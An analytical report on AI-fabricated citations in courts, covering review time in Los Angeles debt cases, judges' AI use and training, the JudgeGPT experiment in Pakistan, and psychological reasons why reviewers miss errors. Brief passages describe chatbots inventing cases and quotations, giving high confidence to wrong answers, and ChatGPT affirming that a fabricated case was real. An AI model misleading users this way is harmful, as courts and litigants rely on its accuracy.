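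Ordinary record-keeping would help too. Robert Conrad, the director of the Administrative Office, told Grassley that his office did not nationally track actions judges took over doubtful uses of AI in court papers, and knew of them only anecdotally. The Volokh Conspiracy infers from this that nobody counts withdrawn rulings either. If so, the federal courts will be unable to tell whether such rulings have become rarer since they issued the guidance. The Volokh Conspiracy expects that some trial judges will add the necessary layers of review and that others, who delegate much of their work to clerks, will not.

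## Caseload and the minutes available for review

Extra checks like those in Judge Wingate's new procedure take time, and many courts have very little for each case. The most detailed evidence comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited judgments of the county's Superior Court and then ran a trial with law students. They measured how well reviewers catch defects in filings generally, such as missing evidence or a wrong sum. They did not look for errors made by AI, so their results apply to those errors only indirectly. But reviewers too rushed to notice that a debt is too old probably won't have time to look up a cited case.

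### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court gives the plaintiff a default judgment. Defendants in Los Angeles respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. In the rest, court staff are the only check on what the plaintiff has filed.

The plaintiffs in the study were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue the borrowers. Under California law, a debt buyer's complaint must state how much the borrower owed when the lender wrote off the debt, when the borrower last paid, the borrower's last known address, and who has owned the debt since. A sworn declaration must support each fact. The debt buyer must also sue within four years of the last payment, and may not request a larger judgment than the complaint asked for.

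The court sends as many as 30,000 debt collection requests a year to its staff for manual review. Its research attorneys, who work for the judges, spend about four minutes on each, which the researchers estimated from the weekly number of requests and the attorney-hours available. In that time, an attorney has to verify more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages, which leaves less than 20 seconds per requirement, or four to five seconds per page. By the earlier estimates, an attorney could confirm in four minutes that four cases exist, but could not read any of them.

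### What the court missed

The audit covered 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. A lawyer on the research team trained law students to check the files against written guidelines, which the team had developed with the court's judges and research attorneys. Three students checked each case independently, and the majority's answer counted. They found that:

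- 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a lawsuit filed too late
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount of the judgment
- 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before getting a judgment

Worledge and colleagues conclude that the court may be issuing more than a thousand erroneous debt judgments a year. Applying the 4% figure to 30,000 requests gives 1,200. But 4% of the 188 sampled is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, or roughly 600 to 2,400 judgments a year.

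An audit of granted judgments cannot show how many bad requests a court turned away, so the researchers had picked about half the cases at the request stage, regardless of what the court later decided. Six of these 92 cases (the paper gives 96 in one place) had defects that should have barred judgment, but the court rejected none of the 92 on any requirement in the audit. With only six defective cases, a court that normally catches a third of such defects would still miss all six about 9% of the time, though a court that normally catches most of them would almost never do so.

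Some of the defects may be debatable. The guidelines followed the requirements the court was checking in September 2025, after the plaintiffs had filed all of these cases. The students also sometimes disagreed with each other. Their answers on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing matched in 88% of cases.

### How long a careful review takes

The students who did the audit took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. The table applies different review times to 30,000 requests a year and assumes that a full-time reviewer works 2,000 hours a year.

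| Type of review | Minutes per case | Hours per year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court staff, estimated | 4 | 2,000 | 1 |
| One student from the audit | 14.1 | 7,050 | 3.5 |
| Three students, as in the audit | 42.3 | 21,150 | 10.6 |

The first two rows differ by about two and a half lawyers. That seems a small number for the largest trial court in the United States, but debt defaults are only part of its work, and the researchers used three students' answers rather than relying on one student's. An experienced court attorney might need less time than a student for an equally careful check.

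The time per case also depends on how many requests arrive. If requests rose by 20% and the attorney-hours stayed the same, the average would fall from four minutes to three minutes and 20 seconds, even if no one decided to check less carefully. Debt collection filings at the court have been rising since the start of 2022.

### The trial with law students

The researchers then tested whether AI could help reviewers. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases. Because the students were new to the work, they had up to ten minutes per case. All the students saw the same checklist of requirements on a website, but one group, chosen at random, also saw recommendations from an AI assistant.

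The assistant, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, retrieves the relevant pages of a case file and extracts quotations and tables from them. The software then searches the file for each quotation and discards any it cannot find. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" based on the remaining material, with links to the quoted passages so a student can check them before accepting the answer.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, which implies that they took about 37 seconds instead of 49. At that rate, they would need a little over four minutes per case for the study's seven requirements, which is about the same pace as the court's staff. Unassisted students would need nearly six minutes.

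Accuracy is a poor guide to how many defects a reviewer catches, because most files meet most requirements. Only six of the 204 files that each group reviewed had a defect in the chain of ownership, so a student who approved every file unread would have been right 97% of the time. The unassisted students were right 88% of the time. A better measure is recall, the share of the real defects that a reviewer finds:

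| Requirement | Defective files | Recall without the assistant | Recall with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Borrower's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 50% | 50% |

The other two requirements, a signed declaration and proof that the borrower had agreed to the debt, had no defects to find.

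These percentages mean that the students found about 67 of 89 defects without the assistant (75%) and 75 with it (84%). Most of that gain comes from one requirement, that the request be consistent with the complaint, where assisted students found six more defects. The other changes are one or two files each. Worledge and colleagues warn that the small number of defects limits what the recall figures can show.

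The assistant also reduced false alarms. On the same five requirements, about half of the defects that assisted students reported were real, compared with about a third for unassisted students. False alarms take up time in a busy court because someone has to rule them out.

Unassisted students caught eight of the 11 defects that should have barred judgment, while the court had caught none of the six in its request-stage sample. But the students also wrongly found a barring defect in 18% of the files that had none. They worked under better conditions than the court's staff, with up to ten minutes per case and a checklist that the court's standard procedure does not include. To separate the effect of time from that of the checklist, researchers would have to give the same reviewers four minutes for some files and ten for others.

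More time alone would probably not be enough, since the unassisted students still missed a quarter of the defects. Some of those misses may have come from students running out of time, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

Students who used the assistant corrected most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working without it avoided on the same files. This is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own check. The bias could get worse or better with daily use. The researchers say their trial was too short to show this, and that court staff have far more experience than students. They plan a year-long study with the court.

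Invented cases might be harder to catch than the defects in this trial, because a reviewer has to search outside the file to discover that a case does not exist, whereas the students had everything they needed in the file. But they might also be easier to catch, because the result of that search is often clearer than whether a debt buyer has proved who owned a debt.

### Caseloads in other courts

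Federal judges have more time per case than the Los Angeles attorneys, but not enough to check everything. U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) counts 458,756 new civil and criminal matters in the federal trial courts in the year to 30 June 2026, 18.8% more than the year before. The number of judgeships stayed at 677 throughout the six years the profile covers. That makes 678 new matters per judgeship, or 584 after weighting each kind of case by how much of a judge's time it usually takes.

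A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has about three hours for each new matter, including hearings, trials and writing. Reading every quoted passage in one brief with 30 citations takes about five hours, by the earlier estimate. This comparison exaggerates the shortage, because law clerks do much of the reading and many cases end before a judge has to rule on a disputed brief. Still, a judge and her clerks cannot check every brief that thoroughly.

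Caseloads also vary widely from place to place. Maine had 293 new matters per judgeship, while western New York had 1,017, up 48% in a year.

These figures have not risen steadily, though. The federal trial courts received slightly more new matters in the year to June 2021 than in the latest year, and had about 65 vacant judgeships on average then, compared with about 22 now. Bankruptcy filings rose by 12.2% to 608,511 in the latest year, according to Law Week Colorado's *Bankruptcies rise 12.2 percent in fiscal year 2026* (2026), but they had reached nearly 1.6 million in 2010.

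Immigration enforcement, rather than AI, probably explains a good part of the latest federal increase of 18.8%. Petitions from immigration detainees, like the one Izzeddin Daghra filed in Michigan, were up more than 8,500% in March 2026 from a year earlier, according to *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026) by TRAC, which tracks federal court records.

State courts handle more than 90% of American civil litigation. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that speakers at a Stanford conference in April described state judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings. In a three-hour morning, that leaves less than two minutes per case.

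Such claims are not official statistics, and at least one from the conference looks wrong. Shlomo Klapper, founder of a legal AI company, said federal filings had grown 346% since 2004. But Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that federal civil filings in 2025, excluding prisoners' cases, were only 14.4% above their average for 2005 to 2022.

### Cheaper drafting and more filings

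Klapper also predicted that AI will increase litigation by making legal work cheaper. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument and compare the effect to the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes each document cheaper to write, people may file so many more that courts have more to check, even if each document contains fewer errors.

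Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, describe how this could happen with a simple model. Suppose a person has a claim worth *v*, a chance *π* of winning it without a lawyer, and a drafting cost *d*, which includes the value of her time. AI removes a share *a* of that cost. Suing without a lawyer is then worthwhile, compared with not suing at all, if

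*πv* ≥ (1 − *a*)*d*

A person with a 10% chance of winning and a drafting cost of $1,000 would sue only over a claim worth at least $10,000. If AI halves the drafting cost, the threshold drops to $5,000. AI may also lead some people to represent themselves instead of hiring a lawyer.

The time needed to check citations depends on the number of filings, the number of citations in each, and the time each citation takes. If filings and citations per filing both rise by half, checking takes 2.25 times as long, even if the time per citation stays the same. The share of citations that AI tools invent would then have to fall by about 56% to keep the number of invented citations constant.

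Filings by people without lawyers have risen. According to Shah and Levy, the share of federal civil cases involving these litigants, excluding prisoners, stayed near 11% for about two decades, then reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. These litigants were involved in 41,490 new cases that year, up from an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022. The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts, and was nearly absent in areas such as patent law.

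Each case also produces more paperwork. By mid-2025, cases with self-represented litigants had an average of 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The average for cases in which both sides had lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. An entry can be a routine scheduling notice, so this is only a rough measure of how much a judge's staff have to read.

Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted complaints contain more citations. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored complaints by self-represented plaintiffs on features typical of AI writing, such as sentences of similar length. Among complaints written without a court's standard form, those with high scores had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 in complaints from before ChatGPT. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would contain about 30 citations instead of 20. Among complaints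 on standard forms, those with high scores had slightly fewer citations than complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson did not check whether the citations were real.

It is less clear that AI caused the increase in filings, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved it. Zhang and colleagues compared rates of self-representation in ordinary civil cases and prisoners' petitions across 89 federal districts. By fiscal year 2025, the rate in ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after adjusting for the earlier trend. This comparison rules out causes that affect both groups equally, but not those that affect only people outside prison, such as rising household debt. Zhang and colleagues work for an AI company, though they used court records for this result.

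Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy. It argues that self-represented filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and that debt and hardship drive people into court without lawyers. It also cites the retreat of federal agencies that used to bring cases for consumers and victims of discrimination.

Debt is the weaker explanation. People who fall behind on debts mostly get sued, so debt would add self-represented defendants, but their number fell slightly. The retreat of federal agencies is a better explanation because it would produce more plaintiffs, particularly in civil rights and consumer cases. It could account for some of the large increase in 2025, although the increase had started earlier.

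Georgetown Law also distrusts the AI-detection software that Shah and Levy used on 1,600 complaints, some of them written by lawyers. The software flagged 18% of the complaints from early 2026. Such tools make mistakes, and no one had tested this one on legal documents. But it flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, which suggests that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI text.

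AI probably explains part of the increase in self-represented filings, but nobody has established how much. Georgetown Law is also right that self-represented litigants are not the only ones who can use AI to file more. Debt collectors can too, and if they did so in Los Angeles, the same attorneys would have more default requests to review.

### Were courts already missing errors before AI?

Courts were overloaded and missing errors long before chatbots, so much of this problem has little to do with AI. Nothing in the Los Angeles audit suggests that AI caused the defects, and most of them are ordinary paperwork mistakes. Liu and colleagues found citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models existed, and they point to a court that discussed a made-up citation in 2009.

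Invented cases used to be rare, so a clerk with four minutes could reasonably assume that the cases in a brief existed. If AI makes invented cases common, the clerk must also check for them in the same four minutes. The effort of writing a brief also used to limit how many documents and citations a person could file. AI has reduced that effort, but confirming that a case supports a claim still takes a reader about as long as before, unless she uses citation-checking software.

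Finding an invented case also creates more work for the judge, which gives an overworked judge some reason not to look for one. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Judge Lee Dunst of New York complains that after finding five non-existent cases in a motion, he had to research the law on lawyers' misconduct instead of settling a routine procedural question.

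Some extra filings are more dangerous than others. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it is still "very, very, very rare" for self-represented litigants to win. A judge is less likely to copy an invented case into a ruling if the side that cited it loses, although the order in the San Diego dog case shows that it can happen. Someone at the court still has to read a filing even if the side that submitted it loses.

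So far, the extra filings have not visibly slowed the federal courts. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases take about as long to finish as they did before the pandemic, and that judges dismiss a similar share of them. The number of judgeships has not changed, so the courts may have managed this through longer hours, more staff or better tools. Judges may also be reading each filing less closely, which would not show up in statistics on case length and outcomes.

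## What judges know about AI and what training changes

A judge with a few minutes for each filing has to choose what to check, and she may choose badly if she does not know what errors AI makes. If she has never heard that a chatbot can invent a court decision, she has no particular reason to check that a cited decision exists. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the false filing in *Mata*, said the possibility had never occurred to him. The judge also needs to know that a real decision may not support the sentence that cites it, so she has to read the decision as well as find it in a database.

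Asking the same chatbot to confirm a case proves little. Schwartz tried that, and ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* was real. A model writes its second answer the same way as its first, and by then the invented case already appears in the conversation as genuine. A chatbot that can search the web may do better, but the judge still has to open the decision it finds.

Research products made for lawyers also make mistakes, though of a different kind. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) points out that these products can draw on real decisions, which reduces the risk of fake cases, but that it is harder to stop them from misdescribing what a case held. If a judge's clerk used Westlaw's AI tool, the cases probably exist, and the judge should spend her time reading the relevant passages. If a party used an unknown tool, she should first check whether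 the cases exist.

Judges don't need much technical skill to check a citation, since they can look up the case without ever having used a chatbot. Even judges who use ChatGPT every day may trust its citations.

### A survey of federal judges

In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 American federal judges. They drew the sample from 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, in proportion to the number of each type. Of those surveyed, 112 (22.3%) replied. Only six of them were appeal judges, so the survey shows very little about appeal courts.

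About 62% of the judges who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. They preferred products made for lawyers, with 38% having used Westlaw's AI research tools and 29% ChatGPT. The most common purpose was legal research; 30% of judges used AI for this themselves, and 40% said their staff did. Only two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, but a false citation can enter a ruling through the research even if a person writes every word.

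Most judges surveyed had received no AI training from their courts. Of the 108 who answered, 49 said that court administrators had not offered any, and 17 were not sure. The other 42 remembered an offer, and 31 of them attended, or about 29% of all who answered. Among district judges, only 17% had attended. The high attendance among those offered training suggests that a shortage of courses is a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest, although judges interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer the survey. These figures don't count what judges learned about AI elsewhere, such as at bar association events.

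The survey also asked what judges allow their staff to do:

| Policy on AI use by staff | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |

The remaining few have no staff. These categories overlap more than the table shows. One judge who formally prohibits AI lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, and another who encourages its use does not let it generate the content of orders.

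### What the judges' answers leave out

Of the 56 judges who said they do not use AI in their work, 15 had already reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Some may not think of Westlaw's research features as AI, in which case they may also not think to check those features for the errors that AI makes.

Judges know less about their staff's use of AI than about their own. A few wrote that they did not know whether their clerks used AI, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underreport their staff's use than to exaggerate it. Judge Neals, whose intern used ChatGPT despite a ban, would probably have answered that nobody in his chambers used it.

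The low response rate is a further problem. With 112 replies, chance alone could move a result by about nine percentage points either way, and the 390 judges who did not reply could move it much further. If none of them used AI, the share of users in the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but random sampling does less to make the results representative than it would have if most judges had replied.

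The survey asked judges which tools they use and whether they had received training, but it did not test what they know. It did not ask whether they could spot a false citation or how often they open a cited decision. Some of the written comments hint at what judges know. One judge wrote that a law clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool it was, so could not have warned others about it.

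Another judge hoped to get access to the AI features of the two big legal databases, trusting that any cases they found would be real. They mostly would be, but the tool could still describe them incorrectly. According to his judge, one law clerk uses only AI that cites its sources and treats it like an eager new graduate. This is sensible as long as he opens the sources. A third judge tells staff that they must always verify AI's output and that citing a hallucinated case is grounds for dismissal. These judges clearly know about invented cases, but they chose to write comments, so they may know more about AI than the judges who didn't.

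### The JudgeGPT experiment in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report an experiment in which some judges received training and others did not, which makes the training easier to evaluate. The experiment included 1,559 trial judges, about half of Pakistan's total, in 118 courts. Pakistan inherited a common-law system from British rule, so its judges also rely on earlier decisions. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. At the start, about 25% of the judges said they were familiar with language models such as ChatGPT, and about 80% said they were familiar with Google or Bing.

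The researchers built a chatbot for these courts, JudgeGPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani decisions and statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten best matching passages, each about two pages long. The answer cites these passages in footnotes that the judge can open. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it has been given, which should make invented cases rarer. But the model can still misread a passage, and a two-page passage from a long judgment may leave out the part that limits the rule.

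The judges were in three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Both courses had six lectures, assignments and a final project. The targeted course ran for three weeks, in 90-minute evening sessions on Zoom. It taught judges what language models do well and badly, including that they hallucinate citations, and had them practise checking answers against the sources. The general course covered research tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

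Judges who took the targeted course used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who had access to it and took the general course, averaging more than 200 prompts after 40 weeks compared with fewer than 50. The targeted-course judges' familiarity with Microsoft Office, search engines and WhatsApp hardly changed, which fits the idea that knowing how to work with AI is separate from general computer skill.

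The course also changed what judges asked JudgeGPT to do. Judges with targeted training asked it to improve or summarise text more often than the general group did. They less often asked open legal questions, such as what the law is on a subject, without providing a document. The course had warned them that such questions are especially likely to produce hallucinations.

That is an improvement, but open questions still made up about 40% of the average user's conversations, and most of those users had taken the targeted course. In about a fifth of prompts, judges handed over a substantial part of the work, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasoning. Using AI to improve text can also introduce errors. The fabricated quotations in *Noland* were in briefs that the lawyer had drafted himself and then "enhanced" with ChatGPT. A judge who asks a chatbot to polish a draft should check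 the quotations afterwards.

### How far training explains the results

The comparison between the courses is weaker than it appears in the table because only some of the judges were assigned at random. Under the researchers' registered plan, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the first 979 judges to sign up would all take the targeted course, about half in early 2024 and the rest that September. Only the 580 who signed up later were split at random among the three groups. The early volunteers differed somewhat from the later ones. For example, the first batch rated their confidence in legal research at 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for the later judges who took the same course.

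The paper also reports some results that include only the later judges from the targeted group. In these results, the share of judges who said they used AI frequently was 7.7 percentage points higher in the targeted group than in the control group, and 6.8 points higher in the group given access and the general course. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in recorded JudgeGPT use is so large that the course probably explains much of it, but the paper does not report that gap for the later judges alone.

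Many judges also used AI without any help from the court. In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group, who had no access to JudgeGPT, said they used GPT or other AI systems in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. That is more than twice the American figure. These judges had volunteered for a technology course, so they were probably more interested in technology than most. Still, a court that provides no AI tool should not assume that its judges avoid AI.

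The researchers then examined 2024 court records, counting as trained only the first 487 judges, who had taken the course in March and April. In the median district, where about 20% of judges belonged to this group, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, though the evidence for this drop is weak (p = 0.082).

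There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the increase. The researchers calculate that it amounts to about 462 extra cases a year for each trained judge, or nearly nine a week, but trained judges sent only about five prompts a week over their first 40 weeks. Each prompt would have to save a great deal of time, unless the course also changed how they worked in other ways. The paper's summary table also gives a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, which cannot be right for a share. Courts across Pakistan closed about 50% more cases in 2024 than in 2023. The analysis removes this national change, but some districts may have sped up more than others for reasons unrelated to AI.

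These records also can't be used to separate the effect of training from that of access, because the group given both access and the general course did not start until February 2025, after the records end. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training. This is a fair description of how much judges used the tool, but nobody has yet tested whether it holds for the number of cases resolved.

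### Did the rulings contain more false citations?

Mehmood and colleagues used appeals and several measures of writing quality to see whether faster work meant worse work. They did not measure hallucinations in rulings, and all of the measures they used could easily miss a false citation.

Only about 19 in every 1,000 resolved cases led to an appeal, so the appeal rate would not reveal a ruling that cited an invented case but was never appealed. Even a real increase in errors might be too small to detect in that rate. Suppose that 1% of trained judges' rulings came to cite an invented case, and that one in twenty of those rulings led to an extra appeal. In a district where a fifth of the judges were trained, this would add only 0.1 appeals per 1,000 cases. The margin of uncertainty in the researchers' estimate is at least that large. The rate could also fall because the extra cases that judges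 resolved were easy and nobody would appeal them. It is too early to know how often higher courts will overturn these rulings.

To assess writing quality, the researchers collected about 4,000 judgments that the judges had submitted through the courses. Detection software classed about 15% of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated, on average. The share was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who had used JudgeGPT with targeted training. The length and readability of judgments and the number of references to statutes and precedents did not change detectably, but the reference count does not distinguish invented precedents from real ones.

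The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5-mini, compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. The model rated the later judgment higher in 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 pairs agreed with the model about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the model's ratings are about as reliable as a lawyer's. But the model and the lawyers were judging clarity, facts and legal reasoning. The paper doesn't describe anyone looking up the citations, so a well-phrased reference to a nonexistent case could even have improved a judgment's rating.

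The researchers have most of what they need to fill this gap. They could search JudgeGPT's own database for the citations in the 4,000 judgments, then look up by hand any that do not match, since the database is incomplete. The judgments from before the course would show how many citations were already wrong. To find misdescribed cases, lawyers would have to read a sample of the cited passages, which would take longer but is feasible.

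A more directly relevant part of the 2024 plan was an "anti-hallucination warning" inside the chatbot for the group assigned chatbot access and the general course. The 2026 paper does not mention the warning, so it is unclear whether any judge saw it. Even if the researchers used it, they could not have isolated its effect, because the plan gave this group both the chatbot and the warning and the control group neither. Testing the warning would require two groups with the same tool and the same course, only one of which sees the warning. The software could then record how often judges in each group opened the footnotes.

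According to the paper's ethics appendix, giving judges access to AI without training may lower the quality of their judgments. The paper's results do not support this concern, because the estimated effect on quality for that group is positive and too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

### When people know the risk and still do not check

Jaitley and colleagues see unmet demand for training among judges, and ignorance plausibly causes many of these errors. For example, a course that taught Schwartz that ChatGPT can invent cases might have prevented his errors.

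The errors of Kathleen Wilson, one of the lawyers in *Withers*, are harder to attribute to ignorance. She knew about invented cases by the time she apologised to the judge, yet she filed more two months later. Kathryn Williams, on the other side, did not follow her firm's rule on verifying AI output. Judge Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins*, although the state had already alerted him to other invented material.

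These examples show that knowing about the risk does not always prevent errors, but they do not show how often errors still happen. Court records mostly contain the failures. If a lawyer or clerk reads about *Mata* and starts opening every cited case, that change does not appear in the records, so they make training look less useful than it may be. They also provide more evidence about lawyers than about judges.

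More judges probably also know that chatbots make up cases than did in 2023, after several years of publicity and hundreds of decisions. A course that only repeats this warning may therefore change little. A course could teach judges more by giving them a real decision with a false description of its holding, or an answer from a paid research tool that relies on an overruled case, and asking them to find the problem.

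Training judges also misses many of the people who do the checking. In American federal chambers, clerks and interns do much of the research, and many stay for only a year or two, so a court would have to keep training new ones as they arrive. In Pakistan, though, trial judges have little research and drafting support, so a course for judges reaches those who do much of the work.

Training also doesn't give reviewers more time. A research attorney in Los Angeles who understands language models perfectly still has about four minutes for a default judgment. To find out whether knowledge or time is the obstacle, a court could test reviewers on the errors AI makes and separately record which cited decisions they open in ordinary work. If reviewers who pass the test still don't open the decisions, more training is unlikely to help. The court would do better to give them more time or require the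 drafter to attach the decisions.

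## Why fluent text lowers scrutiny

A reviewer who knows that AI invents cases, and has time to look up some of the cases cited, still has to choose which ones to check. Psychology suggests three reasons she might check too few.

Readers take correct form and confident prose as signs of care. A brief with complete citations, the right legal terms and no typos looks like the work of someone who has read the cases. Psychologists call the ease of reading a text its fluency, so this can be called the fluency effect.

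Automation bias depends on trust in the source rather than the text. It probably led law students in the Los Angeles trial to accept some of their AI assistant's mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that researchers documented the bias in aviation and other settings long before language models existed.

A draft can also act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls the final judgment towards it. A judge who edits a draft ruling begins with its authorities and conclusion, and will tend to stay closer to them than if she had begun with a blank page.

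| Effect | Must the judge know that AI was used? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | No | She opens fewer citations in a polished brief than in a clumsy one |
| Automation bias | Yes | She accepts a research tool's answer that her own research would have contradicted |
| Anchoring | No | Her ruling keeps authorities and reasoning from the draft that she would not have chosen herself |

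A judge usually can't tell whether a lawyer used AI to write a brief, so automation bias is a poor explanation for why she believes the brief. If she suspects AI was used, she will probably trust it less. Automation bias matters more inside chambers, where a clerk has chosen the tool and expects it to be useful.

### The near miss in *Lacey v. State Farm*

In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, nearly put invented law into an order. A federal court in California had appointed him special master, an outside expert who handles part of a case for the judge. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm and wanted Wilner to inspect internal records that the company was withholding as confidential legal communications.

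One party's lawyers sent Wilner a ten-page brief with 27 citations. About nine were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. In his sanctions order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), he writes that the authorities "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him, so he looked them up to learn more. He calls it "scary" that they did not exist, and scarier that he almost included them in a judicial order.

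He had looked up several of the decisions on Westlaw. One was *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, a real California case from which the brief quoted a long passage that strongly favoured Lacey. The passage is not in the opinion. He could not find another helpful case, *Booth v. Allstate*, by its citation or by searching for the two names. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon and asked them to check both.

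Two hours later they sent a new version without the false quotation or *Booth*. An associate wrote that these had been "inadvertently included". The new quotation from *National Steel* was genuine but had the wrong page number, and about half a dozen AI errors remained elsewhere in the brief. Wilner learned of these errors only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath and told a senior lawyer to check every citation personally. Trent Copeland, a lawyer at one of Lacey's two law firms, had used several AI tools to write an outline. Lawyers at the other firm had copied it into the brief without knowing where it came from, and apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research.

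Wilner refused to consider the brief, denied Lacey the records she wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. About $26,100 of that covered his own time and related fees for dealing with the problem.

Wilner did not know that AI was involved when he first read the brief, so the fluency effect can explain why it persuaded him, but automation bias cannot. As in Rudy Renfer's brief, the law was also roughly right, and Wilner acknowledged that the false citations "weren't too far off the mark". State Farm's lawyers had not yet had a chance to answer the brief, because both sides had filed at the same time.

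But Wilner opened the decisions because the brief had interested him in them, which is the opposite of what the fluency effect predicts. A careful judge wants to read a cited decision that seems to settle the main question. The errors he missed at first were probably in places that interested him less. They included at least one invented authority besides *Booth*, the only one he had found. Good prose may therefore hide false citations on minor points better than those on central ones, though a single case is weak evidence for that.

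### Polish without substance

Trusting a well-formed brief used to be reasonable. To write a brief with 30 complete citations, a lawyer had to find 30 cases, and she had probably read at least part of most of them. Now that lawyers use language models, a brief's form is much weaker evidence of the work that went into it.

A confident tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law, including recent changes to it, and recorded their self-reported confidence. High-confidence error rates were 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied outdated rules, yet its average reported confidence was 9.1 out of 10.

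In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with American public defenders, one participant said that the AI in Westlaw and Lexis will "produce text that sounds reasonable" but often cites cases that do not support it. The participant gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions, even though nothing in the case supports that.

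Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had experts mark whole judgments written by AI. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must pass an exam in which they write a judgment on a set of facts. The researchers entered three AI models in the 2025 exam and gave them access to statutes and earlier rulings, which human candidates did not have. Experienced judges and Chamber members from the examining committee marked the results. Passing required 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

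| Model | Legal substance (of 90) | Language and style (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Bielik, a smaller Polish model | 5 | 3 | 8 |

All three judgments failed and scored zero for their use of legal provisions, some of which do not exist. GPT-4.1 earned 70% of the marks for language but only a third of those for substance, and its judgment addressed a legal problem that the facts did not raise. One comment on it was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the researchers report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the examiners.

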